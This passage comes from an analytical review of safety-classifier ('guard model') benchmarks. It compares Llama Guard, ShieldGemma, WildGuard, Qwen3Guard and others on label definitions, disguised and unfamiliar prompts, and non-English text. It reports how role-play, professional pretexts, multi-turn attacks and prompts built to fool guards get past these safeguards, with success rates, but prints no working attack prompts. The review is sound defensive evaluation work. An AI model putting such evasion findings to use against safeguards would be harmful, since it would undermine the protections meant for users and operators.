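Mo and colleagues do not report how many of the original labels changed, but their results for ToxicChat and OpenAI's set give a rough idea. About 13% of these texts were harmful under the original labels, and the paper's accuracy and F1 scores are possible only if between 15% and 24% are harmful under the new ones. Part of the increase may come from judging whole conversations, because ToxicChat's original labels cover only the user's prompt.

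The next table shows results on test items from the other seven datasets, before and after Mo and colleagues trained each guard on GuardZoo's labels.

| Model | Accuracy, as released | F1, as released | F1, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 76.1 | 80.2 | 91.3 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 63.7 | 75.6 | 90.9 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 68.1 | 75.1 | 90.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 70.0 | 69.9 | 90.5 |
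| Llama Guard 2 | 67.7 | 65.5 | 90.6 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 52.1 | 55.3 | – |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 45.1 | 25.2 | 89.9 |

As released, ShieldGemma 9B beats Llama Guard 3 8B on F1 but loses on accuracy. In most outside tests, Llama Guard 3 has the higher F1. ShieldGemma's two scores together imply that it correctly flagged about 56% of all items and correctly passed less than 8%. At least 37% of the items must have been safe, because Llama Guard 2 correctly passed that many, so ShieldGemma flagged about 80% of the safe items. These false flags lowered its accuracy, but its F1 is still high because even a program that flagged everything would have an F1 between 73 and 77, about the same as ShieldGemma's.

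Combining rules is the most likely cause. ShieldGemma only gives a yes-or-no answer about one rule at a time, but Mo and colleagues also scored it on naming the violated categories, where it did far better than Llama Guard. So they probably ran it once for each of the 15 categories. If so, and if its mistakes were independent across categories, a false-alarm rate of about 10% per category would be enough to flag 80% of the safe items. The same 9B model flagged 10% or less of the harmless text in PHTest and in POLY-GUARD's social media data.

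A model's relative performance can change greatly between benchmarks. Llama Guard 3 1B scored 78.0 on the English prompts in GuardBench, just ahead of ShieldGemma 9B's 77.4, but it is 50 points behind ShieldGemma 9B on GuardZoo. The two benchmarks contain different texts, so new labels can't explain the whole change.

The last column of the table is the strongest evidence that definitions of harm cause much of the disagreement between tests. Mo and colleagues took eight released models, the six in the table and two smaller versions of Qwen3Guard, and trained them on the same labels. The models' F1 scores differed by up to 55 points before this training and by at most 1.6 points after it, when the 2B ShieldGemma was level with the 8B Llama Guard 3. Training on a common definition should not have closed the gap so completely if the weaker models had been unable to recognise harmful text.

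However, the training and test items came from the same seven datasets, so the models could also have learned patterns specific to those datasets. To check this, Mo and colleagues kept ToxicChat and OpenAI's set out of training. On those two sets, under the new labels, the trained ShieldGemma 9B had an F1 of 65.6 and Llama Guard 3 8B had 66.1, still almost equal. Qwen3Guard 8B, which had led both before training, fell to 36.9.

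## Unfamiliar prompts and disguised harmful requests

Qwen3Guard 8B's fall after retraining shows that a guard model can handle one collection of prompts well and another badly. People who want a harmful answer also disguise their requests, for instance by putting them inside a story, a role-play or a professional pretext. Public scores help a company only if they predict how a guard will handle prompts its developers never saw.

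### Harmful content and attempted jailbreaks

Tests with disguised prompts often mix the task of detecting harmful requests with the task of detecting attempts to get past a chatbot's safeguards. A message can contain either one without the other. *AprielGuard* (2025), a paper from the software company ServiceNow about its own guard model, labels them separately.

| | Harmless content | Harmful content |
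|---|---|---|
| No attempt to get past safeguards | A greeting | A plain request for dangerous instructions |
| Attempt to get past safeguards | An order to ignore earlier text and write a harmless word | A dangerous request inside a role-play |

If a jailbreak attempt only orders the model to write a harmless word, a guard that judges content should allow it, while a jailbreak detector should flag it. *AprielGuard* credits WildGuard, but not Llama Guard or ShieldGemma, with jailbreak detection. However, WildGuard has no separate verdict for jailbreak attempts. Its developers trained it to detect disguised harmful requests and to allow harmless requests disguised in the same way. Its training data contains about 31,500 disguised prompts, half of them harmless.

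*Trust The Typical* (2026) counts every disguised prompt in WildGuard's data as harmful, including those that WildGuard's developers labelled harmless. It reports that its own detector beats WildGuard even on WildGuard's training prompts, but a guard that had learned those prompts' original labels perfectly would be marked wrong on every disguised harmless one.

The opposite mistake is to test a detector of suspicious instructions on plain harmful requests. In *GuardNet* (2026), a small detector from the company ProtectAI scores an F1 of 1.0 on a test set that overlaps with public data and 0 on prompts from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. The paper treats this as evidence of memorisation. But ProtectAI designed the detector to find prompt injection, and JailbreakBench's list consists of plainly worded requests, so the detector could score 0 on them even if it had memorised nothing.

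In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained word-frequency classifiers on four collections made up largely of jailbreaks and tested them on five other sources, mostly lists of plain harmful requests. Every classifier had an F1 below 0.43. Since 97% of the test prompts were harmful, this means each classifier caught less than about 28% of the harmful prompts. Majhi and colleagues describe this as a failure on unfamiliar sources, but the task had also changed, because the classifiers had learned how jailbreaks are worded and then had to recognise harmful requests without that wording.

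### Tests that resemble the training data

A guard has an advantage when its test prompts come from the same source as its training prompts, even if no prompt appears in both. Prompts from one source tend to share topics, length, phrasing and a definition of harm, and a guard can learn to rely on these similarities.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured this advantage using simple classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the area under the ROC curve was 0.996. When Fomin tested on each dataset after training only on the others, it was 0.912. Across four language models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

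This is partly because 11 of the 17 datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier could label those prompts correctly by recognising the dataset. Another classifier could identify the source dataset 96.6% of the time. On datasets that mixed both kinds of prompt, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower without training on the same source.

WildGuard has this advantage on WildGuardTest, which comes from the same source as the model's synthetic training data. The table shows Rao and colleagues' F1 scores for prompts. It includes the stricter of the two guards that NVIDIA made by retraining the first Llama Guard.

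| Model | Disguised prompts | Plain prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (first version) | 32.6 | 70.5 | 37.9 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 46.1 | 85.6 | 39.5 |
| NVIDIA's stricter version of Llama Guard | 74.5 | 82.0 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4 | 81.6 | 93.4 | 11.8 |
| WildGuard | 85.5 | 91.7 | 6.2 |

If 45% of the disguised prompts are harmful, as in the whole test, a program that flags every prompt would score about 62 on them. Both versions of Llama Guard score well below that. If the share is 45%, the first version caught between 19% and 26% of the disguised harmful prompts and Llama Guard 2 caught between 30% and 47%, assuming their flags were at least as accurate as random flagging.

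Rao and colleagues trained WildGuard again without the disguised training examples. F1 on disguised prompts fell from 85.5 to 77.1, while the average over the five public prompt sets fell by only 1.5 points. The examples therefore helped most with disguises of the same kind.

WildGuard still scored 77.1 on disguised prompts when none were included in its training data, 31 points ahead of Llama Guard 2, so training on them explains only a small part of its lead. The test data was still not unfamiliar, because the reduced training set contained plain synthetic prompts and the researchers had made the disguised test prompts by rewriting prompts of that kind.

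Disguising harmful prompts doesn't always lower a guard's score. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) tested 35 open guards, including their own, on a range of benchmarks. On S-Eval, Llama Guard 3 8B caught 43% of the plain harmful prompts and 42% of the disguised ones, and Llama Guard 4 caught 36% and 45%. All the S-Eval prompts in this test are harmful, so a guard that reacts to suspicious wording scores higher on the disguised ones without losing points for false alarms. The larger YuFeng-XGuard model, which was trained on S-Eval data, caught 81% and 95%.

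### Young's new prompts

Young's study, which also found ShieldGemma 2B very sensitive to its prompt template, mainly tested whether guard models' scores on public prompts carry over to new ones. Ten models each classified 1,445 prompts once. Public sources supplied 1,300 of the prompts: plain requests from JailbreakBench, two collections of known jailbreaks, and ordinary conversations. The other 145 were new. More than half of the new prompts present the request as research or company business, and they generally avoid openly harmful wording.

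The table shows accuracy in per cent for eight of the models.

| Model | All prompts | Harmless | Harmful | Public | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 85.3 | 91.2 | 82.0 | 91.0 | 33.8 |
| WildGuard | 82.8 | 91.8 | 78.0 | 87.1 | 41.5 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 81.0 | 88.0 | 77.1 | 84.8 | 46.9 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 62.4 | 94.3 | 44.9 | 66.2 | 27.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 59.9 | 64.1 | 57.6 | 60.9 | 51.0 |
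| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 55.5 | 65.7 | 49.9 | 56.2 | 49.7 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 54.7 | 95.9 | 32.2 | 57.5 | 29.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 48.4 | 97.3 | 21.8 | 51.1 | 24.8 |

Every model in the table was less accurate on the new prompts. Young concludes that benchmark scores are misleading and that companies should judge guards mainly by how little accuracy they lose on new prompts. By that standard, Granite Guardian 3.2 5B is the best model and Qwen3Guard is the worst.

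But the new prompts are also more often harmful: 135 of 145 (93%), compared with 800 of the 1,300 public prompts (62%). A program that never flagged anything would treat both groups identically, yet its accuracy would fall by more than 31 points, from 38% on the public prompts to 7% on the new ones. This difference alone lowers the accuracy of models that flag little, such as Llama Guard 3 8B, on the new prompts.

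Comparing recall avoids the problem. Young does not give recall for the two groups separately, but it can be estimated by assuming that each model was equally accurate on harmless prompts in both:

recall = (accuracy × all prompts − accuracy on harmless prompts × harmless prompts) / harmful prompts

For WildGuard this gives

Public: (0.871 × 1,300 − 0.918 × 500) / 800 = 0.84

New: (0.415 × 145 − 0.918 × 10) / 135 = 0.38

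The study's list of sources includes 100 more harmless prompts than its totals do, so the count of 500 comes from the totals. The next table gives the estimates for all eight models as percentages.

| Model | Recall, public | Recall, new | Fall in recall, points | Fall in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91 | 30 | 61 | 57 |
| WildGuard | 84 | 38 | 46 | 46 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 83 | 44 | 39 | 38 |
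| ShieldGemma 2B | 49 | 23 | 26 | 39 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 34 | 25 | 9 | 28 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 59 | 50 | 9 | 10 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 22 | 19 | 3 | 26 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 50 | 49 | 2 | 7 |

The correction barely changes the drop for WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, which really did do worse on the new prompts than on the public ones. It removes about two-thirds of the drop for ShieldGemma 9B and nearly all of it for Llama Guard 3 8B. Llama Guard 3 8B did badly on the new prompts because it had already missed almost four in five of the harmful public ones.

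The assumption about harmless prompts matters little because only ten of the new prompts are harmless. WildGuard's recall on the new prompts was between 37% and 45%, regardless of how it classified those ten. Llama Guard 3 8B's recall was between 19% and 27%, so it may not have fallen at all.

A small drop in recall is also a poor reason to choose a model. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B's recall barely fell, but it caught only half of the harmful prompts in either group and flagged about a third of the harmless ones. Balanced accuracy on the new prompts, estimated using each model's accuracy on all harmless prompts, would be about 66% for Granite Guardian 3.3 8B, 65% for WildGuard, 60% for ShieldGemma 9B, 58% for Llama Guard 3 8B and 57% for Granite Guardian 3.2 5B. WildGuard scores higher than ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B on this estimate, even though its recall fell far more than theirs.

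Some of the new prompts labelled harmful would not count as harmful under most guards' rules. Examples in the paper's appendix include an emotional appeal for a late refund and a question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. Neither ShieldGemma's four rules nor Llama Guard's categories mention refunds, so a guard that allows the refund appeal is applying its policy correctly. Young also acknowledges a possible bias towards attack styles that seemed likely to succeed. The recall figures for new prompts may therefore underestimate the guards' recall on real traffic.

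Two of the ten models sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard did so in 13.6% of its responses, and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%. Young warns that the guard then becomes a source of harmful text. In an ordinary set-up, though, users never see the guard's output, because software reads it to find the verdict. The more likely danger is that the software treats an answer without a verdict as "safe".

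### Memorised prompts or a different kind of prompt

WildGuard and Qwen3Guard may have done better on the public prompts because some of those prompts were in their training data. Young raises this possibility but says the study cannot prove it. The new prompts were also of a different kind from the public ones, which could have lowered recall even if neither model had been trained on any public test prompts.

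New prompts written in the style of the old ones would help to separate the two explanations. A guard that had memorised the public prompts should do badly on the new ones, while a guard whose only weakness was professional pretexts should do well. Young's new set has only ten direct requests for dangerous help, too few to show which explanation is right.

The pattern of errors is better explained by a change in the kind of prompt than by memorisation of the public prompts. Across all the models, the error rate was 97% on new prompts with a business pretext and 77% on those with a research pretext. No model could have memorised either group, so the difference must come from the prompts. Among the public prompts, error rates were between 9% and 28% on JailbreakBench's categories but about 55% on the two jailbreak collections. If memorisation explained the good public scores, the guards should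 have done well on those collections too, unless they had trained only on JailbreakBench.

Fomin's experiment supports the same conclusion. Its classifiers lost 8 to 16.5 points on unfamiliar datasets, even though the comparison did not rely on testing them on their own training prompts. Those classifiers were much simpler than guard models, so guard models may lose a different amount.

Even so, training and test data often overlap. Oblakov and colleagues found that their own model's training data overlapped with at least 21% of the prompts in Aegis 2.0, 10% of S-Eval's disguised prompts and 3% of ToxicChat. They also note that NVIDIA trained its Nemotron Safety Guard partly on data derived from Aegis 2.0, which overlaps with the test examples.

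This overlap doesn't seem to have raised their scores much. The Nemotron model had the highest F1 on the Aegis 2.0 prompts, at 0.87, but four other guards scored 0.86. Oblakov's own model scored 0.82, lower than most of the 15 models in the main comparison. These scores can't show how either model would have done without the overlap.

Datasets can also resemble each other because they draw on the same source. *ExpGuard* (2026), a paper on moderation in specialised fields, measured how much its prompts overlap in meaning with those in other datasets, and found an overlap of 18.6% with BeaverTails and 5.1% with WildGuard's data. It attributes the higher figure to HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of conversations, from which both ExpGuard and BeaverTails took prompts. WildGuard's training data also includes prompts from HH-RLHF, so BeaverTails is not a fully unfamiliar test for WildGuard.

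The evidence therefore suggests that a change in the kind of prompt caused most of WildGuard's drop in performance, though some memorisation remains possible. Either way, a company relying on the public score would overestimate how well the guard will handle new pretexts.

### Guards under attack, alone and with a chatbot

Some jailbreak tests count how many attacks the guard catches. Others put the guard in front of a chatbot and count how many attacks produce a harmful answer. Usually, far fewer attacks produce a harmful answer than get past the guard, because the chatbot refuses many of the requests the guard lets through.

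In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues at IBM (2025) tested guards alone on two mixtures of datasets. They trained four classifiers on sources from one mixture and kept the other for testing on unfamiliar sources. They also tested two existing guards, Llama Guard 2 and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.0.

| Model | Recall, first mixture | Recall, second mixture | F1, first mixture | F1, second mixture |
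|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, trained on the first | 96 | 91 | 97 | 67 |
| BERT, trained on the first | 92 | 75 | 94 | 58 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 73 | 50 | 83 | 47 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 92 | 94 | 91 | 56 |

Recall was lower on the second mixture for BERT and DeBERTa, which are small language models, and it fell even more for Llama Guard 2. The drop for BERT and DeBERTa looks like the loss of an advantage from being tested on data from the same sources as their training data, but the researchers had not chosen either mixture with Llama Guard 2's training data in mind. The second mixture may suit Llama Guard 2 less well.

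Granite Guardian's F1 fell by 35 points even though its recall rose slightly. Harmful prompts made up 16% of the first mixture and under 4% of the second, and a smaller share of harmful prompts lowers precision. The model's false-alarm rate also rose, from about 2% to 5%. If that rate had stayed the same, its F1 on the second mixture would still have been only about 77. A lower F1 on unfamiliar prompts therefore does not by itself show that a guard recognises fewer of the harmful ones.

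*GuardrailAgent* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports that Llama Guard 4 detected 54% of jailbreaks collected from real users and between 49% and 100% of other attacks, depending on the kind, while flagging 0.1% of harmless prompts. So at least in that test, there was room to lower the model's cut-off for flagging prompts.

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measured both outcomes for WildGuard and the first Llama Guard, using Meta's Llama 3 8B as the chatbot. The table gives percentages averaged over nine kinds of attack.

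| Set-up | Attacks that passed the guard | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone | – | 23.7 |
| Llama Guard, checking prompts | 70.4 | 22.7 |
| Llama Guard, checking answers | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| WildGuard, checking prompts | 35.2 | 14.3 |
| WildGuard, checking answers | 15.8 | 15.8 |

Llama Guard let through 70% of the attacks when it checked prompts, but the chatbot then stopped most of them. Adding Llama Guard cut the attacks' success rate by only one percentage point, because the chatbot would have stopped nearly as many without it. WildGuard cut the success rate by nine points, but it had a comparatively high false-alarm rate on harmless prompts.

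The last column gives the fair comparison between checking prompts and checking answers, and the two differ by less than two points for either guard. The middle column makes checking answers look far better, but its figure for answers counts only harmful answers that the guard failed to stop, so the chatbot's own refusals count in the guard's favor.

Results also vary widely by type of attack, which the averages don't show. When checking prompts, WildGuard let through 3% of jailbreaks collected from real users, compared with 56% for Llama Guard. In one test where attackers spread a harmful request over several messages, WildGuard let through 76% of attacks and Llama Guard 97%. In another such test, where the attacker adapted to the chatbot's replies, more than 90% of attacks succeeded whether the chatbot was protected by WildGuard, Llama Guard or no guard at all.

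*HE-Guardrail* (2026) found a larger benefit from Llama Guard on a different set of six attacks. Tested alone, the guard let through 38.7% of attempts. Adding it to the chatbot reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 11.0% to 7.1%. Attacks spread over several messages again got past the guard almost every time.

WildGuard's best-known result comes from a test in which Rao and colleagues sent 2,000 disguised harmful prompts and 250 disguised harmless ones to Tulu 2, an open chatbot, with each guard checking both prompts and answers. The attacks succeeded 79.8% of the time without a guard, 53.1% with Llama Guard 2, 12.4% with NVIDIA's stricter version of Llama Guard and 2.4% with WildGuard. The strictness of NVIDIA's model also led to refusals of 16% of the harmless prompts, compared with 0.4% for WildGuard.

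The prompts came from WildJailbreak, whose disguises resemble those in WildGuard's training data because the researchers used the same method to produce both. That probably explains why WildGuard did so much better here than in the test by Wang and colleagues, on both attacks and false alarms. OR-Bench contains prompts that look harmful but are not, and WildGuard blocked 13% of even the less difficult ones. As with the HarmBench rewrites in the calibration study, a high catch rate under attack does not mean that the guard's scores are far above the cut-off.

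The choice of chatbot matters as much as the choice of guard. When Rao and colleagues replaced Tulu 2 with a version trained to refuse such prompts, only 2.3% of attacks succeeded without any guard. Adding WildGuard lowered this to 0.7%, and adding Llama Guard 2 lowered it to 1.9%. The gap between the two guards was about one percentage point, down from more than 50 with the original Tulu 2.

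## Languages other than English

Almost every score discussed so far comes from English text, but a prompt in Tamil can be as unfamiliar to a guard model as a disguised prompt in English. In several tests, the English ranking does not hold for other languages, and WildGuard, which often leads in English, drops the most.

Google's model card lists English as ShieldGemma's only supported language. *PL-Guard* (2025), a benchmark for Polish, lists eight for Llama Guard: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. This list apparently applies to the later versions, since the paper also mentions their 14 categories. In *CultureGuard* (2025), a paper from NVIDIA, Joshi, Paul and colleagues write that WildGuard has no dedicated support for languages other than English and that ShieldGemma has some support for them, which is more than Google claims in its model card.

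### Four European languages

GuardBench includes German, French, Italian and Spanish translations of its English prompts. The requests and labels stay the same, so a lower F1 than in English comes from the language or the translation rather than a different mix of harms. The table compares each model's F1 in English with its average over the four translations.

| Model | English | Four translations | Loss, points |
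|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 90.1 | 85.5 | 5 |
| MD-Judge | 86.1 | 68.5 | 18 |
| NVIDIA's stricter version of Llama Guard | 85.0 | 82.4 | 3 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 82.8 | 73.8 | 9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 82.5 | 77.4 | 5 |
| Llama Guard (first version) | 81.6 | 71.9 | 10 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 78.0 | 67.4 | 11 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 77.4 | 71.6 | 6 |
| Flag everything | about 76 | about 76 | 0 |

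MD-Judge ranks second of the eight models in English and seventh in translation. ShieldGemma 9B's score drops only slightly more in translation than Llama Guard 3 8B's, although Llama Guard officially supports all four languages and ShieldGemma supports none of them. But ShieldGemma's English score is only just above that of a program that flags everything, and its score in translation is about four points below that program's.

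These scores don't show which kind of error increased. ShieldGemma 9B's F1 in translation is consistent with a recall of 56% to 87%, assuming its flags were at least as accurate as random ones. In English, the possible range is 63% to 100%. Because the ranges overlap, the loss could come from more misses, more false alarms or both.

### How much comes from the base model

Granite Guardian lost only five points, even though IBM trained it on English data alone. Prasanna Sattigeri, who led the project, told IBM Research that the result came from starting with a strong multilingual model. By this explanation, a language model trained on many languages already represents a German threat and its English translation in similar ways, so a guard that learns to flag the English version will often flag the German one too.

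Llama Guard 3 fits this explanation, since the 1B version loses twice as much as the 8B. NVIDIA's stricter version of Llama Guard fits it less well, because it loses three points while the first Llama Guard, which has the same base model, loses ten. A strict guard may score harmful prompts so far above the cut-off that they stay above it even when translation makes the guard less certain. How readily a guard flags text therefore matters, as well as how well its base model reads German.

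Joshi and colleagues' results also suggest that English training can waste some of the base model's ability. They built a test set in nine languages from NVIDIA's English safety data. A language model picked out the examples tied to a particular culture and replaced names, festivals, food and other details with local ones. Google Translate then translated the text. The table shows average F1 on the prompts for three models derived from Llama 3.1 8B.

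| Model | F1, nine languages |
|---|---|
| General chatbot model, given the safety rules in its prompt | 77.6 |
| Guard that NVIDIA trained on English data | 63.9 |
| Guard that NVIDIA trained on translated data in nine languages | 84.8 |

The general model, which had no guard training, beat the English-trained guard by almost 14 points. Training on a few languages was enough to fix this weakness. Joshi and colleagues trained guards on two, four and twelve languages and tested them on 17. F1 on prompts was 79.1 with two training languages, 84.3 with four and 85.3 with twelve. These tests favour NVIDIA's guards because the same process produced both the test data and the guards' training data.

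Replacing the cultural details raised the guard's average over eight multilingual tests from 81.7 to 82.8, a smaller effect than translating the training data had. On the same tests, Granite Guardian 3.1 8B, which IBM trained only on English, averaged 78.7. It beat Llama Guard 3 (63.9) and Llama Guard 4 (57.8), which Meta says support several languages. Joshi and colleagues did not test ShieldGemma or WildGuard.

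### WildGuard's test in 17 languages

Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, used GPT-4o to translate WildGuard's own test set into 16 languages. They asked native or proficient speakers to judge 50 items per language from their training and test data. The translations scored 81 out of 100 on average. Individual annotators often disagreed, but their majority verdict on whether a text was harmful was almost always the same for the English and the translation, so translation rarely changed the correct label.

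The paper does not report scores for ShieldGemma or WildGuard, but *YuFeng-XGuard* does. The two laboratories' average F1 scores for Llama Guard 3 on prompts are close, at 68.0 and 68.5. The table gives Alibaba's results.

| Model | English | French | Japanese | Arabic | All 17 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 88.8 | 81.3 | 72.2 | 52.8 | 74.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 76.8 | 70.9 | 64.0 | 64.1 | 68.5 |
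| Llama Guard 4 | 74.4 | 63.3 | 59.9 | 58.2 | 62.4 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 56.6 | 48.2 | 47.6 | 40.5 | 47.2 |

On average, the models rank in the same order as in English, but WildGuard's lead over Llama Guard 3 shrinks from 12 points to six. In Arabic, WildGuard falls behind both versions of Llama Guard, although Arabic isn't one of Llama Guard's supported languages either.

The F1 scores are enough to show that WildGuard misses a larger share of harmful prompts in Arabic than in English. About 45% of the prompts in the English test are harmful. WildGuard's recall was at least 80% in English and between 36% and 64% in Arabic, assuming its flags were no worse than random.

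On chatbot answers from the same test, WildGuard's score drops from 75.5 in English to 66.1 over all 17 languages, about the same as Llama Guard 3's 66.3. ShieldGemma 9B drops less, from 43.4 to 41.0, but its English score was already much lower.

### Toxic text

RTP-LX contains more than 1,000 toxic prompts per language, which people translated and annotated by hand. *YuFeng-XGuard* reports these F1 scores.

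| Model | English | French | Japanese | Arabic | All languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 88.8 | 78.9 | 61.7 | 20.5 | 50.8 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 84.1 | 71.1 | 64.7 | 40.8 | 54.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 54.9 | 49.1 | 49.6 | 46.6 | 46.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.0 | 39.1 | 52.5 | 44.4 | 44.3 |

ShieldGemma does much better on this test than on WildGuard's, probably because two of its four rules cover hate speech and harassment. It trails WildGuard in English but leads overall across languages. Assuming every prompt is toxic, WildGuard's recall fell from 80% in English to 11% in Arabic, while ShieldGemma's fell from 73% to 26%.

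Llama Guard's scores change far less between languages, but it misses most of these prompts even in English because its categories leave out much ordinary abuse and swearing.

The losses are much smaller on RTP-LX's chatbot answers. ShieldGemma 9B scores 90.3 in English and 86.0 overall, while WildGuard scores 82.2 and 80.1. In Arabic, WildGuard scores 78.0 on answers and 20.5 on prompts. *YuFeng-XGuard* does not explain the difference between answers and prompts or report the share of answers that are toxic. If most answers are toxic, a guard could have a high F1 while flagging many of the harmless ones.

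Kumar and colleagues also measured recall on collections of toxic text, including Thai tweets. Tweets contain the slang and spelling that people actually use, unlike translations.

| Model | English | Portuguese | Ukrainian | Thai tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 23.7 | 53.5 | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 40.0 | 53.8 | 9.6 | 11.5 |
| NVIDIA's stricter version of Llama Guard | 80.3 | 86.5 | 62.8 | 67.3 |

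Llama Guard 3 caught only 11.5% of the toxic Thai tweets, though Thai is one of the eight languages it supports. NVIDIA's stricter guard, which has an older base model, caught 67%, so Llama Guard 3's policy may account for much of the gap, rather than an inability to read informal Thai. Another possible explanation is that NVIDIA's guard flags most Thai text, harmful or not. These recall scores can't rule that out because they cover only toxic items.

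On one set of prompts that mix languages, Llama Guard 3 scored 79.8, almost the same as its 79.7 on the English originals. Llama Guard 2 fell from 77.5 to 65.9, and MD-Judge from 91.2 to 50.0.

A large drop in score outside English can also come from the test set rather than the guard. On XSafety, another multilingual set, Llama Guard 3's F1 fell from 60.8 in English to 25.7 in other languages. The best of Kumar and colleagues' own guards, which they had trained on 17 languages, fell almost as far, from 72.1 to 35.3. Because even a multilingual guard lost about half its score, the translations or the automatically produced labels are more likely to be the problem than the guards.

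### Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil

Researchers at Singapore's government technology agency and a local university built RabakBench around Singlish, an English-based creole with words from Malay, Hokkien and Tamil (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025, *Lost in Localization*). They assembled 1,341 Singlish texts from local web forums, rewritten forum comments and prompts that language models had written to fool guards. Three language models labelled the texts by majority vote. GPT-4o mini then translated them into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, guided by examples from professional translators.

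About 77% of the texts are unsafe, so a program that flags everything would have an F1 of about 87. The table shows the guards' F1 scores.

| Model | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 | 47.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 54.8 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 46.8 | 51.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 82.3 |

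ShieldGemma 9B averaged 31.7 and scored almost the same in Chinese. It ranked eleventh of the 13 systems tested, ahead of only Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails and Google's Perspective API.

WildGuard scores far higher than both versions of Llama Guard in Singlish but far lower in Tamil. Its Tamil score implies that it caught about 1% of the unsafe texts and called nearly everything safe. The Tamil translations are poor (rated 2.5 out of 5 on average), but they can't be the main cause of the low score, because Qwen3Guard scored 83.3 on the same texts. Chua and colleagues contrast WildGuard's average of 47.3 with the 86.1 its developers published for English, and attribute the gap to local language. Most of the gap comes from Malay and Tamil, not Singlish slang.

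Llama Guard 4's rise in Tamil is harder to interpret. Its recall was 58% to 71% in Tamil and 37% to 42% in Chinese. The model may also have flagged more of the safe texts, which barely affects F1 when fewer than a quarter of the texts are safe.

The low scores are partly due to differences in policy. The labelling instructions count a complaint about a long queue as misconduct if it contains a swear word, but neither ShieldGemma's rules nor Llama Guard's categories cover that. The test is also somewhat unfair to Llama Guard 3, because about a fifth of the Singlish texts were generated by language models to evade five guards, including Llama Guard 3.

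Scores for single categories better separate the effect of language from the effect of policy, because the rule and the underlying texts stay the same across languages. On hateful text, for which Google has a rule, ShieldGemma's F1 fell from 52.3 in Singlish to 29.9 in Chinese. Llama Guard 3's fell from about 58 to between 48 and 52, depending on severity. So ShieldGemma does have a language gap, and it is wider than Llama Guard 3's.

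Chua and colleagues also argue that guards raise false alarms on local expressions. They say that people use a Singlish phrase about jumping onto the metro track to express frustration, and that most guards flag it as self-harm. But their own labelling instructions give a sentence with that phrase as an example of suicidal thoughts, so flagging it would be correct under those instructions. The paper reports no false-alarm rates that could settle the point.

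### False claims in eight languages

In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) tested whether guards flag requests to write articles about false claims. They collected claims that fact-checkers in eight regions had refuted, turned them into 440 templates, and filled in people and places from 195 countries. Team members translated the templates by hand. Each guard judged 83,660 prompts per language, and the table shows the percentage it flagged.

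| Model | English | French | Arabic | Urdu | Nepali | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 6.1 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 10.2 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 42.6 | 37.8 | 46.7 | 50.3 | 42.2 | 9.1 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

ShieldGemma detected 6% of the prompts in English and 0% in Igbo, so language can explain at most six percentage points of its failure in Igbo. None of Google's four rules covers misinformation, so Khan and colleagues wrote one that bans demonstrably false claims. Google had not trained the model on such a rule, and applying it requires knowing which claims are false. The claims in the prompts circulated in 2025, a year after ShieldGemma's release.

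Llama Guard 3 shows a clearer language gap, flagging 43% of the prompts in English and only 9% in Igbo. The list of supported languages is again a poor guide to how many prompts the model flags, since it flagged more in Arabic and Urdu, which are not on the list, than in French, which is. Khan and colleagues attribute Llama Guard 3's improvement over Llama Guard 2 mainly to the new defamation category.

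A higher rate in Urdu could mean better detection or a greater tendency to flag Urdu text in general. Khan and colleagues could have checked this using the 400 prompts about true claims that they had written and translated into all eight languages. They used those prompts to test a fact-checking system based on web search, but did not run the guards on them.
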